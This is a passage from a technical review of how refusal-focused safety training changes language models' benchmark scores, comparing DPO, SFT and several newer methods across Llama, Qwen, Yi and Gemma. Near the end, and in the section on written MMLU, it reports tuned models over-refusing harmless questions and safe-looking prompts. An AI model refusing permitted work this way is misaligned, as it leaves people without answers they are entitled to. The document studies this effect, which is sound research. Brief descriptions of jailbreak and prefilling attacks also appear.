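Even the one-sentence prompt lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.7 points compared with no prompt. Testing the original model with that sentence and the tuned model without it would have made refusal tuning appear to raise the score by 2 points. Barmina and colleagues avoided this error by testing both models without a prompt.

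### What stronger preference training adds

Kumar and colleagues trained three abliterated models on refusal pairs, using both ordinary DPO and their own curriculum version. They used about 7,400 pairs per model and repeated each training run with three seeds. The score differences between the two methods show how much the curriculum reduces capability compared with ordinary DPO.

Their method first estimates how hard each pair is for the model. The untrained model answers the prompt, and a small encoder turns that answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer into vectors that represent their meaning. The score is

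$$m = \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{safe}}) - \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where each $e$ is one of these vectors and the cosine is higher for texts with more similar meanings. Suppose the model's own answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the refusal and 0.3 to the harmful answer. Then $m$ is 0.5 and the pair counts as easy. With the two similarities reversed, $m$ is −0.5 and the pair comes late in training.

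The pairs are then split into three stages of increasing difficulty. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones, so a quarter of the way through, the model trains on the easiest half. Between stages, the current model replaces the frozen copy in the DPO loss.

This last step lets the model move further from its starting point. In the worked example for DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient fell from 0.5 to about 0.12 as the model moved away from its frozen copy. A new copy resets the measured movement to zero, so pairs start the next stage with a weight of 0.5 again. By the end of training, the gap between the log probabilities of safe and unsafe answers was about 2.5 times as large as after ordinary DPO, even though two of the three models trained for the same number of steps and the third for fewer.

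The extra training reduced the share of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, from 22.2% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, from 38.1% to 13.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 10.3% to 2.6% for Yi-1.5-9B. All three models also lost accuracy on MMLU, by 2.0, 0.9 and 3.0 points respectively. Each loss is larger than the variation between seeds can explain. The loss for Qwen3-8B is also somewhat larger than the 0.6 points that the choice of questions could produce at Singh's median flip rate.

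HellaSwag results were mixed. Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.3 across seeds, and Yi-1.5-9B hardly changed. Llama-3-8B lost 3.2 points, but its scores varied so much between seeds that the interval runs from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 0.3.

Across these runs, the standard deviation between refusal-tuning seeds was 0.0 to 0.6 points on MMLU, but on HellaSwag it ranged from 0.1 for Qwen3-8B to 1.7 for Llama-3-8B. A single HellaSwag score for the tuned Llama model could easily be off by 2 points from the choice of seed alone, and the limited number of questions adds further error.

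Larger safety gains did not come with larger capability losses. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in harmful answers, 24.8 points, and the smallest loss on MMLU. Yi-1.5-9B had a drop of 7.7 points and lost over three times as much on MMLU as Qwen. Yi therefore lost about ten times as much on MMLU for each point of reduction in harmful answers, partly because ordinary DPO had already made Yi quite safe and had left more harmful answers to remove in Qwen.

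Yi might have lost more with the standard settings. Kumar and colleagues trained it for four passes per stage instead of five because the fifth had slightly lowered the quality of its answers.

The original releases of the three models had little room to improve. The largest gain was on SORRY-Bench, where the Llama model's harmful answers fell from 6.7% after ordinary DPO to 3.8% after the curriculum. For these models, Kumar and colleagues report only how safe the answers were and how well the model ranked safe answers above unsafe ones, so the results don't show whether another round of safety training harms a model that has already had one.

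### Extra training for models that already refuse

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They used the released instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion), all of which had already gone through preference training. They wanted to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or surround it with instructions to ignore safety rules.

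The researchers collected 2,949 harmful requests and rewrote them using about 20 styles of attack. They gave each model the training portion, kept the prompts it answered unsafely, and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from another model, so every model had its own set of DPO pairs. Most of the safety gains came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smallest Qwen model, which kept improving steadily with more data. The released versions used between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs. Renting the hardware for the largest runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

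The tests used topics and attack styles that were not in the training data. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers. It agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, slightly more than the raters agreed with each other.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who release their models as HPAI-BSC, measured general ability with the average of the six tests in the OpenLLM Leaderboard. In the descriptions published with the models, they report that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 45.3% before and after training, while the attack success rate fell from 34.7% to 3.8%. The averages for the two largest models rose by 0.2 points. HPAI-BSC's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO* reports an average of 48.8% before and after, but this is weaker evidence that safety training preserves ability, because 32.2% of attacks still succeeded after training, down from 47.1%.

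An average can hide a loss on one test. If five scores stay the same and the sixth falls by 3 points, the average falls by only 0.5, and a gain elsewhere could cancel that. The stable averages rule out a broad decline, but they don't show that MMLU or HellaSwag would have stayed the same.

The group also ran a version of MMLU in which the model writes its answer. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 0.726 to 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its average on the six tests rose slightly. The other three models' scores fell by 0.003 to 0.035.

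The score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a written answer shares with the correct option. The usual version divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts. If the correct option is "the pancreas" and the model writes exactly that, it scores 1. If it writes "Insulin is made in the pancreas, a gland behind the stomach", the answer contains both words of the correct option but is 11 words long, so it scores $4/13 \approx 0.31$. A correct reply of about 100 words would score roughly 0.04, almost the same as the tuned Llama model's average.

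Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that the collapse is related to over-refusal, but refusals probably don't explain all of it. The model did start to refuse harmless prompts, turning down about 35% of a set chosen because they look harmful. If it had refused the same share of exam questions and answered the rest as before, its score would have fallen only to about 0.47. Longer or differently worded answers probably account for much of the remaining drop. As with InstructGPT's loss on the reading test DROP, a word-overlap score doesn't distinguish a change in how a model answers from a change in what it knows.

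The learning rate alone doesn't explain the collapse. The larger models used a rate ten times that of the smaller ones, so each update could change them more. But Qwen2.5-72B used the same high rate, and its score on the written test fell only from 0.771 to 0.768, according to HPAI-BSC. The Llama model also became far safer than the Qwen model, with an attack success rate of 0.9% versus 12.5%.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. With 100,000, Qwen2.5-72B's average on the six tests fell by roughly 6 points, or about 10% of its original value. Llama-3.1-8B's average stayed fairly stable, but it did much worse on the written version of MMLU. The extra pairs came from other sources, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of these changes. Still, a result from a few thousand pairs may not hold for a developer who uses many times more.

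### Safety examples mixed into instruction tuning

Researchers found small changes in scores as early as 2023. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained pretrained models to follow instructions and refuse at the same time. They used LoRA with 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 0 and 2,000 safety examples containing refusals. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, were enough to make the answers considerably safer. Without any, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand.

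The "before" model in this study had the same instruction training without the safety examples, which isolates the effect of the refusals. But the two models come from separate training runs, so some of the difference between them is due to chance.

Bianchi and colleagues used BoolQ, the school science test OpenBookQA, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense and is the closest of the three to HellaSwag. In their main experiment on LLaMA-7B, no score fell by more than 0.6 points compared with the model trained without safety examples. That drop was on OpenBookQA, where it amounts to three of the 500 questions. It occurred with only 100 safety examples, and with 1,000 the score was 0.4 points higher than with none. The scores do not fall as the number of safety examples grows, though they should if the refusals were doing harm. On PIQA, the model scored 79.3% with 2,000 safety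 examples and 79.7% with none.

Falcon-7B, a second model, also showed no trend. Its BoolQ score was slightly higher with every amount of safety data than with none, and its largest loss was 1.0 point on OpenBookQA, or five answers.

These results may not apply to a model that has already learned to follow instructions and is then trained only on refusals. The mixture had at least ten ordinary examples for every safety example, and the ordinary examples may have protected the model's general ability. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against such mixtures in DPO, because adding ordinary preference pairs to their data made the models less safe in every test they ran. They compared only attack success, so their results don't show whether the ordinary pairs would have protected general ability.

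### Typical changes and outliers

The table shows the main results, with all scores as percentages. For Barmina and colleagues and for Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, the first number in each cell is the score before tuning. For Bianchi and colleagues, it is the score of the model without safety examples. For Kumar and colleagues, the two numbers are the scores after ordinary DPO and after curriculum DPO, in that order. "Other tests" is the average of six tests for Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues and of three for Bianchi and colleagues. Each study measured harmful answers differently, so numbers in that column can be compared only within a study.

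| Source and model | Method | Safety examples | MMLU | HellaSwag | Other tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barmina and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | SFT | 7,019 | 84.4 → 80.2 | 63.8 → 64.1 | – | 17.1 → 0.0 |
| Kumar and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Curriculum DPO | 7,371 | 59.9 → 57.9 | 59.7 → 56.5 | – | 22.2 → 13.9 |
| Same, Qwen3-8B | Curriculum DPO | 7,390 | 71.0 → 70.1 | 79.1 → 80.0 | – | 38.1 → 13.3 |
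| Same, Yi-1.5-9B | Curriculum DPO | 7,375 | 62.9 → 59.9 | 70.1 → 70.3 | – | 10.3 → 2.6 |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 2,153–6,410 | – | – | 45.3 → 45.3 | 34.7 → 3.8 |
| Same, Llama-3.1-70B | DPO | 2,153–6,410 | – | – | 57.5 → 57.7 | 27.4 → 0.9 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 2,153–6,410 | – | – | 48.8 → 48.8 | 47.1 → 32.2 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-72B | DPO | 2,153–6,410 | – | – | 61.8 → 62.0 | 23.5 → 12.5 |
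| Bianchi and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | SFT, mixed data | 2,000 | – | – | 63.9 → 63.7 | – |

Training on a few thousand safety examples typically seems to lower MMLU scores by zero to three points. Sun and colleagues measured a loss of 1.5 points after SFT on refusals, in the middle of that range. HellaSwag changed by less than one point in three of the four comparisons, and the fourth, on Llama-3-8B, is too noisy to draw a conclusion from. These are rough estimates from a handful of models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

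Barmina and colleagues reported the largest loss on MMLU itself, 4.2 points. Their data were unusually repetitive, so the loss may be due more to that training set than to SFT on refusals in general. Llama-3.1-70B's collapse on written answers was much larger, but its average on the other tests held steady, so a matching loss of knowledge is unlikely. The loss of about 6 points after 100,000 pairs is harder to dismiss because it appeared in the six-test average.

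*AlphaAlign* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model reason about whether a request is safe before answering, and reports no loss of world knowledge and some gains in mathematics. The order of training alone can decide how much general ability a model loses. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models were trained in sequence to decline harmful requests and to decline questions they could not answer reliably. General ability fell substantially when safety training came first, but when it came second, general ability held up and the models still learned both kinds of refusal.

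Most of these papers introduce a training method or dataset, so their researchers had reason to choose settings that preserved general ability. For example, one team shortened the training of Yi-1.5-9B, and another, which studied two kinds of refusal, continued with the order that did less damage. A developer who tunes a model for refusals without checking general ability during training could see larger losses than those in the table.

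## Which training objective costs the most?

Published score drops come from different models, datasets and amounts of training, so they can't be used to tell whether one objective does more damage than another. A fair comparison has to train the same starting model with each objective. Two teams have done this, and in both experiments DPO on safety pairs did the most damage to a Llama model, lowering its MMLU score by 5 to 6 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score by less than half a point.

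Both teams were testing their own new method for protecting general ability, and they ran the competing methods themselves. They had little reason to tune those methods well, so a developer who tunes DPO carefully might lose less general ability.

### Eight methods from the same starting models

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used each of eight existing methods to train a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models, as released, already refused most harmful requests. The safety data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 27,000 training examples. Each example contains a prompt, two answers, a safe or unsafe label for each answer, and a ranking of the answers by helpfulness. The safety labels and the ranking can conflict, because a detailed reply to a harmful question may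 rank as more helpful than a refusal and still be unsafe.

Three of the methods are ordinary DPO and differ only in which answer counts as preferred:

- Safety DPO uses the safety labels.
- Helpfulness DPO uses the helpfulness ranking, even when the more helpful answer is harmful.
- Mixed DPO uses half of each.

The other five combine safety with helpfulness or with some protection for it:

- **Safe RLHF** trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Reinforcement learning then maximizes helpfulness minus a penalty for harm. The weight of the penalty, λ, goes up during training when the answers are too harmful and down when they are not.
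- **MoCAN** and **PeCAN**, both from *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), calculate λ once, before they train the language model. They then add up helpfulness and weighted safety into a single score and train on the resulting preferences with a loss like DPO's. MoCAN takes its scores from separate reward and safety models. PeCAN takes them from two language models that have already had preference training, by comparing how likely each answer is before and after that training.
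- **W-DOOR**, from Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combines SFT on refusals with a second term that makes harmful answers less likely. In the SFT part, the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot", count for more.
- **BFPO**, from *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024), sets a target for how far apart training should move the two answers.

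BFPO's loss is easiest to compare with DPO's in the same notation. Let $w$ now stand for the more helpful answer and $l$ for the less helpful one, and let $s$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The loss on one pair is

$$\left(d_w - d_l - \frac{\tfrac{3}{2}s_w - \tfrac{1}{2}s_l - \alpha}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are constants. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, chosen here for illustration, the target gap is 1 if only the more helpful answer is safe and 0.5 if both are. It is −0.5 if neither is safe and −1 if only the less helpful answer is. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. BFPO's loss rises again once the gap passes the target, which limits how far any one pair can move the model.

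Niu and colleagues used the official code and settings for the five combined methods but chose their own settings for DPO: one pass through the data, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and an unusually small $\beta$ of 0.001. In the worked example for DPO, $\beta$ was 0.1, and a gap of 20 between the two answers cut the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.12. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the same gap leaves the weight at 0.495, and it would take a gap of 2,000 to cut it to 0.12. The frozen copy therefore did very little to limit how far the model moved away from it.

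The table shows MMLU accuracy and the attack success rate, both in percent. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and the columns headed "Seven sets" give a simple average over HarmBench and six similar sets.

| Training | Llama: MMLU | Llama: HarmBench | Llama: seven sets | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: HarmBench | Qwen: seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.79 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 71.71 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
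| Safety DPO | 57.78 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 71.35 | 18.3 | 11.3 |
| Helpfulness DPO | 60.47 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 71.66 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| Mixed DPO | 60.48 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 71.56 | 18.7 | 11.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 58.91 | 41.3 | 20.2 | 70.77 | 32.3 | 17.7 |
| PeCAN | 60.44 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 71.83 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| MoCAN | 63.88 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 71.71 | 17.8 | 11.2 |
| W-DOOR | 62.50 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 70.25 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| BFPO | 63.98 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 71.72 | 11.3 | 8.0 |

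At Singh's median flip rate, a full run of MMLU can distinguish a loss of about 0.6 points from noise. Six of the eight methods lowered Llama's score by more than that, but only Safe RLHF and W-DOOR did so for Qwen.

This threshold accounts only for error from the choice of questions. Niu and colleagues describe the error figures beside their scores as standard deviations over three runs. But nearly all the MMLU figures are between 0.36 and 0.40 points, about the standard error expected from the number of questions alone, so they are probably standard errors calculated by the test program. If so, the variation between training runs is unknown, though it would have to be very large to explain a six-point loss.

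### Training for helpfulness also lowers MMLU

Helpfulness DPO lowered Llama's MMLU score by 3.3 points. The same training raised the model's attack success rate on HarmBench from 7.5% to 57.3%. Since the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests, learning to refuse cannot have caused the drop in MMLU.

Some of the six points that Llama lost to safety DPO therefore probably have nothing to do with safety. Both runs used the same dataset and the same weakly restrained form of DPO, and either could damage general ability regardless of which answer is preferred. Attributing 3.3 points to preference training and the other 2.7 to safety would be too simple, because learning to comply and learning to refuse may do different kinds of damage. The mixed run doesn't fit this split either. It scored 60.48, the same as helpfulness DPO, but would have scored about 59.1, halfway between the other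 two runs, if the damage grew in proportion to the share of safety labels.

The models wrote out their MMLU answers, so some of the extra 2.7 points may come from refusals or badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge.

Safe RLHF also caused a large loss in capability without improving safety. It lowered Llama's MMLU score by 4.9 points and raised the attack success rate on HarmBench to 41.3%. A study that reported only the MMLU scores before and after training could easily have presented the drop as a necessary tradeoff for safety.

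### Small losses without a safety gain

Safety DPO lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only 0.4 points, but it didn't make the model safer. Qwen's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 13.8% to 18.3%. Part of the rise may be chance, since HarmBench has only 400 prompts and the difference has a standard error of up to 2.6 points. The average over the seven sets also rose slightly, from 10.7% to 11.3%. We therefore can't infer much from the small MMLU loss about how much capability Qwen would lose if it were trained to refuse more.

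MoCAN is similar. It left both models' MMLU scores where they were, and the average attack success rate rose slightly for both.

Only W-DOOR and BFPO made Qwen clearly safer. W-DOOR reduced the average attack success rate from 10.7% to 3.8% and the MMLU score by 1.5 points. BFPO reduced the attack success rate to 8.0% with no measurable loss in capability. On Llama, safety DPO achieved the lowest average attack success rate, 4.3%, but lost 6.0 points on MMLU. PeCAN reached 4.6% and lost 3.4 points, so the loss can differ by almost a factor of two even when the gain in safety is similar.

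This ranking depends on the safety test. On SORRY-Bench, safety DPO and PeCAN reduced Llama's harmful answers from 34% to 15% and 13%, while W-DOOR and BFPO reduced them only to about 30%. On HarmBench, W-DOOR and BFPO both did better than safety DPO.

BFPO appears to offer the best trade-off between safety and capability in the experiment, but it also used different data. Niu and colleagues note that it trains on a mixture of safety and general data. In its original form, it draws equal-sized batches from a safety dataset and a helpfulness dataset. W-DOOR's original loss also includes a term for ordinary instructions. The stable MMLU scores may come from this extra data rather than the objective. Separating the two effects would require training safety DPO on the same mixture.

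### SFT and DPO on the same refusals

Sun and colleagues compared SFT and DPO more directly, using the same 10,000 prompts and the same refusals for both. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. Other copies had added protection, such as LoRA, model merging, data mixing or gradient projection.

SFT went through the data three times and DPO once, both in batches of 128, so SFT made about 234 updates and DPO about 78. $\beta$ was 0.2, so the frozen copy restrained the model far more than in the experiment by Niu and colleagues.

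The next table reverses the scale, so higher safety scores mean safer answers. StrongReject measures how well a model resists two kinds of jailbreak. The average also includes refusal rates on three sets of harmful or offensive prompts.

| Training | Llama: MMLU | Llama: StrongReject | Llama: four safety tests | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: StrongReject | Qwen: four safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
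| None | 71.07 | 56.6 | 62.7 | 73.50 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| SFT | 70.00 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 72.00 | 90.5 | 85.4 |
| DPO | 66.21 | 97.7 | 72.9 | 73.43 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 69.00 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 72.14 | 95.5 | 88.4 |

On Llama, SFT lowered capability less than DPO did (1.1 points against 4.9) and produced a safer model on average. On Qwen, SFT raised the safety average more than DPO did (30 points against 17) but also lowered capability more (1.5 points against 0.1).

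DPO alone lowered Llama's score by 4.9 points, but after SFT it lowered the score by only one more point, so the drops from the two stages don't simply add up. A developer who measured DPO on its own would have overestimated the drop it causes after SFT.

### How precise the comparison is

All of these MMLU scores are multiples of 1/1,400, as they would be if the test had 1,400 questions, about a tenth of MMLU, although the paper's appendix doesn't mention a subset. If so, Llama answered 15 fewer questions correctly after SFT, 68 fewer after DPO and 29 fewer after both. Qwen answered 21, 1 and 19 fewer, respectively.

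The paired standard error for a test of this size is about 1.0 point. The 95% interval for Llama's loss from DPO runs from about 2.9 to 6.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain that loss. For SFT, the interval runs from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 3.0 for Llama, and from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 3.5 for Qwen. These intervals may not fully account for randomness in the written answers.

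Before either team trained it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.50% in one team's experiment and 71.71% in the other's. The small number of questions may also explain this gap of 1.8 points, which is larger than most of the losses measured for Qwen.

The difference between SFT and DPO is clear for Llama, at 53 questions. For Qwen it is 20 questions, which could be chance. Smaller Qwen2.5 models provide some evidence that SFT lowers this family's scores more than DPO does. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 points from SFT and 0.7 from DPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost 0.6 and 0.4, but it scored only 37% before tuning, so its score had little room to fall. SFT also produced the larger gain on StrongReject at every size.

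The two experiments gave similar results for DPO. Training on safety pairs lowered Llama's score by 6.0 points in one and 4.9 in the other, and Qwen's by 0.4 and 0.1. The teams used slightly different versions of Llama, different preferred answers and values of $\beta$ that differed by a factor of 200, so one odd setting is unlikely to have produced the pattern. Sun and colleagues' result is the better evidence that DPO can leave Qwen's scores nearly unchanged, because their training did make the model safer.

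### SFT and DPO on HellaSwag

Neither experiment includes HellaSwag results, but Zhao and colleagues report them in the paper that introduced W-DOOR. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's small Gemma-2-2B-It for ten passes through 400 harmful prompts with safe and harmful answers, plus 400 ordinary instructions. The total loss gave the ordinary instructions a weight of 0.8 and the safety objective 0.2, so every method in this comparison had some protection against capability loss.

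The researchers also inserted the beginning of a harmful answer into many training prompts, so the model would learn to stop partway and refuse. They tested the trained model with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

| Training | Llama: HellaSwag (%) | Llama: prefilling attacks (%) | Gemma: HellaSwag (%) | Gemma: prefilling attacks (%) |
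|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 54.7 | 53.6 | 34.6 |
| SFT | 56.4 | 7.1 | 51.3 | 1.0 |
| DPO | 56.4 | 21.0 | 47.8 | 6.0 |
| W-DOOR | 57.3 | 3.4 | 50.7 | 0.5 |

DPO lowered benchmark scores at least as much as SFT on both models and protected them less. Gemma's 5.8-point drop on HellaSwag is large, since HellaSwag scores changed by less than a point in most other comparisons. Training for ten passes over a small dataset may partly explain it. Zhao and colleagues found that W-DOOR also preserved more general ability on MMLU than the other methods they trained.

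The researchers attribute DPO's weaker protection to its loss. As the gap between the two answers grows, DPO does less and less to raise the refusal's probability, even if the refusal is still unlikely, whereas SFT keeps pushing at full strength. After a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave the safe answers a lower probability than the original model did. The DPO loss allows this, as in the earlier example where both answers became less likely.

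In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found SFT more effective than DPO at reducing harmful answers. They trained three open-weight models with both objectives and then with a variant that updates only a small part of the network. The improvements they report for that variant imply an average attack success rate of about 5.2% after plain SFT and 8.6% after plain DPO.

### The same method at different strengths

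The same training method can change a model more or less strongly depending on its settings. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used PeCAN to train Alpaca-7B, an older model that followed instructions but often complied with harmful requests. They tried three values of λ, the weight given to safety. The model gave safe answers 48% of the time with λ at 0.15 and 91% of the time with λ at 3.2. With MoCAN, the rate stayed between 40% and 50% at all four values they tried. The 3.4 points that Llama lost after PeCAN training in the experiment by Niu and colleagues therefore reflect only one setting of the method. A weaker setting might have lowered the score less but also improved safety less.

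The effect of safety training also depends on the starting model. In the study by Kim and colleagues, human raters judged 93% of the model's answers safe after Safe RLHF, compared with 43% before safety training. But Niu and colleagues found that Safe RLHF made both of their models less safe. Those models already refused most harmful requests, so they had little room to become safer, and a reward for helpfulness may have weakened their refusals.

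SafeDPO, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, needs no reward model and no λ. It starts from pairs ranked by helpfulness and corrects them with the safety labels:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If only the less helpful answer is safe, the two answers swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The loss is DPO's with one added constant, the margin $\Delta$:

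$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(d_w - d_l) - m\Delta\bigr)$$

Here $w$ is the preferred answer after the correction, and $m$ is 1 when the pair has one safe and one unsafe answer and 0 when both are safe. Kim and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\Delta$ of 10. With these values, a pair with a gap of 20 has a weight of 0.9997 in the gradient, compared with 0.12 under ordinary DPO. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the gap reaches 100.

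SafeDPO gave safe answers 97% of the time, as measured by a model that scores harm. DPO trained on answers ranked by safety reached 77%, or 94% with SafeDPO's margin added. Most of the difference between the two methods in this test may therefore come from the margin, which makes training push harder on each pair. Kim and colleagues argue that the corrected pairs matter more, since SafeDPO was already very safe without a margin.

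A stronger push could also lower MMLU scores more. Kumar and colleagues got a similar effect by replacing the frozen copy between stages of training, and their models scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on safety and helpfulness but not on exam questions, so its effect on general knowledge is unknown.

Their helpfulness results can't fill this gap. Human raters called 87% of the answers helpful before safety training and 50% after SafeDPO. But the questions came from a safety dataset and many were harmful. Correctly refusing a harmful question doesn't count as a helpful answer, so the decline mostly reflects the intended change in behavior.

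Even with the objective fixed, the choice of pairs affects the result. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into two halves, based on how much the prompt reduced the model's uncertainty about each answer, and trained models on each half with standard DPO. In the balanced half, the reduction was similar for both answers, while in the other half it differed a lot. Mistral-7B-Instruct was safer when trained on the balanced half, by 1.3% on StrongReject and 4% on XSTest, and did about 1% better on AdvGLUE, a test of language understanding with deliberately confusing wording. These differences are small compared with Llama's losses from DPO, but as large as many of the gaps between objectives on Qwen.

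## Why does accuracy fall in some models and hold in others?

In two experiments, DPO lowered Llama's MMLU score by about five points and barely changed Qwen's, so the objective alone can't explain the losses. Safety updates may disrupt parameters that other tasks also depend on, or the model may retain the knowledge but stop producing the right answers. The training data, the order of the training stages and the model itself may matter too, and several of these causes can act at once.

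### Conflicting gradients

Each step of refusal tuning moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way against the gradient of the safety loss:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ points in the direction in which the safety loss rises fastest. Now take any loss $L_{\text{gen}}$ that measures general ability, such as how badly the model predicts correct answers to ordinary questions, and call its gradient $g_{\text{gen}}$. For a small enough step, the general loss changes almost in a straight line:

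$$L_{\text{gen}}(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx L_{\text{gen}}(\theta) + \langle g_{\text{gen}}, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Putting the safety step in place of $\Delta\theta$ gives the change in general loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{gen}}, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

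Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a general gradient of $(1, 0)$, a safety gradient of $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and a step size of 0.1. The inner product of the gradients is $1 \times (-0.6) + 0 \times 0.8 = -0.6$, so a step of refusal tuning raises the general loss by 0.06 and lowers the safety loss by about 0.1. If the safety gradient were $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the general loss would fall by 0.06, and refusal tuning would improve general ability. If it were $(0, 1)$, the general loss would not change.

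Sun and colleagues use this approximation to explain part of the alignment tax, but it doesn't imply that the tax must be large. In a model with 8 billion parameters, two gradients pointing in unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001 and would hardly interfere. A noticeable loss requires systematic overlap, with both tasks relying on the same directions in the parameters.

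The straight-line approximation also gets worse over hundreds of steps, because the gradients change as the model moves. If the model starts at a minimum of the general loss, $g_{\text{gen}}$ is zero and the formula predicts no harm, even though moving far enough from the minimum would cause some. A higher loss also doesn't always mean lower accuracy, since a model can assign the right letter a lower probability and still choose it.

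The best evidence for interference is an experiment in which Sun and colleagues blocked it by removing the overlapping part of each update. DPO then no longer lowered Llama's MMLU score, but the model also resisted jailbreaks less well, so weaker safety training may explain some of the difference. They did not measure gradient conflict directly, so it is unknown whether the gradients conflict more in Llama than in Qwen. They also mention the data, the training settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks as other causes.

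### Lost knowledge or withheld answers

A lower score can mean that training erased knowledge from the model, or that training suppressed it, so that the model still has the knowledge but doesn't produce it. Better prompts or a little more training might recover suppressed knowledge, but the model would have to relearn anything that was erased.

*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) uses retraining to check whether a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge or whether that knowledge resurfaces after further fine-tuning. A similar test could show whether refusal tuning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. A researcher would give the original and tuned models the same short training on ordinary questions that contain none of the facts in MMLU, and then test both again.

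Suppose the original model scores 70% and the tuned one 65%, and both then get extra training on new questions. The original model needs this training too, because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. If the tuned model rises to 69.5% and the original stays at 70%, the tuned model must still have had the knowledge it seemed to lack, because the new questions could not have taught it. If the tuned model stays at 65%, it is more likely that the knowledge was erased. None of the teams that measured MMLU losses seems to have run this test, so the available evidence is less direct.

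*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used SFT to train three instruction-tuned models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. It then tested them on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that a model answers in its own words, and used GPT-5 to sort the answers. The table gives percentages before and after the training.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
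|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63.1 → 48.5 | 19.8 → 19.2 | 17.2 → 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.3 → 39.5 | 30.3 → 20.6 | 24.5 → 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 68.2 → 45.5 | 19.6 → 12.6 | 12.2 → 41.9 |

Refusals rose by 15 to 30 points, while wrong answers became rarer or stayed about as common, so most of the lost correct answers probably turned into refusals. If training had erased facts without making the models refuse more often, wrong answers would have become more common. Training could still have erased facts, because a model that has lost a fact may refuse instead of guessing.

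An over-refusal test such as XSTest would not have revealed that Llama was refusing more trivia questions. The training that nearly doubled those refusals also cut its refusals of XSTest's safe prompts, which only look harmful, from 26.4% to 12.4%.

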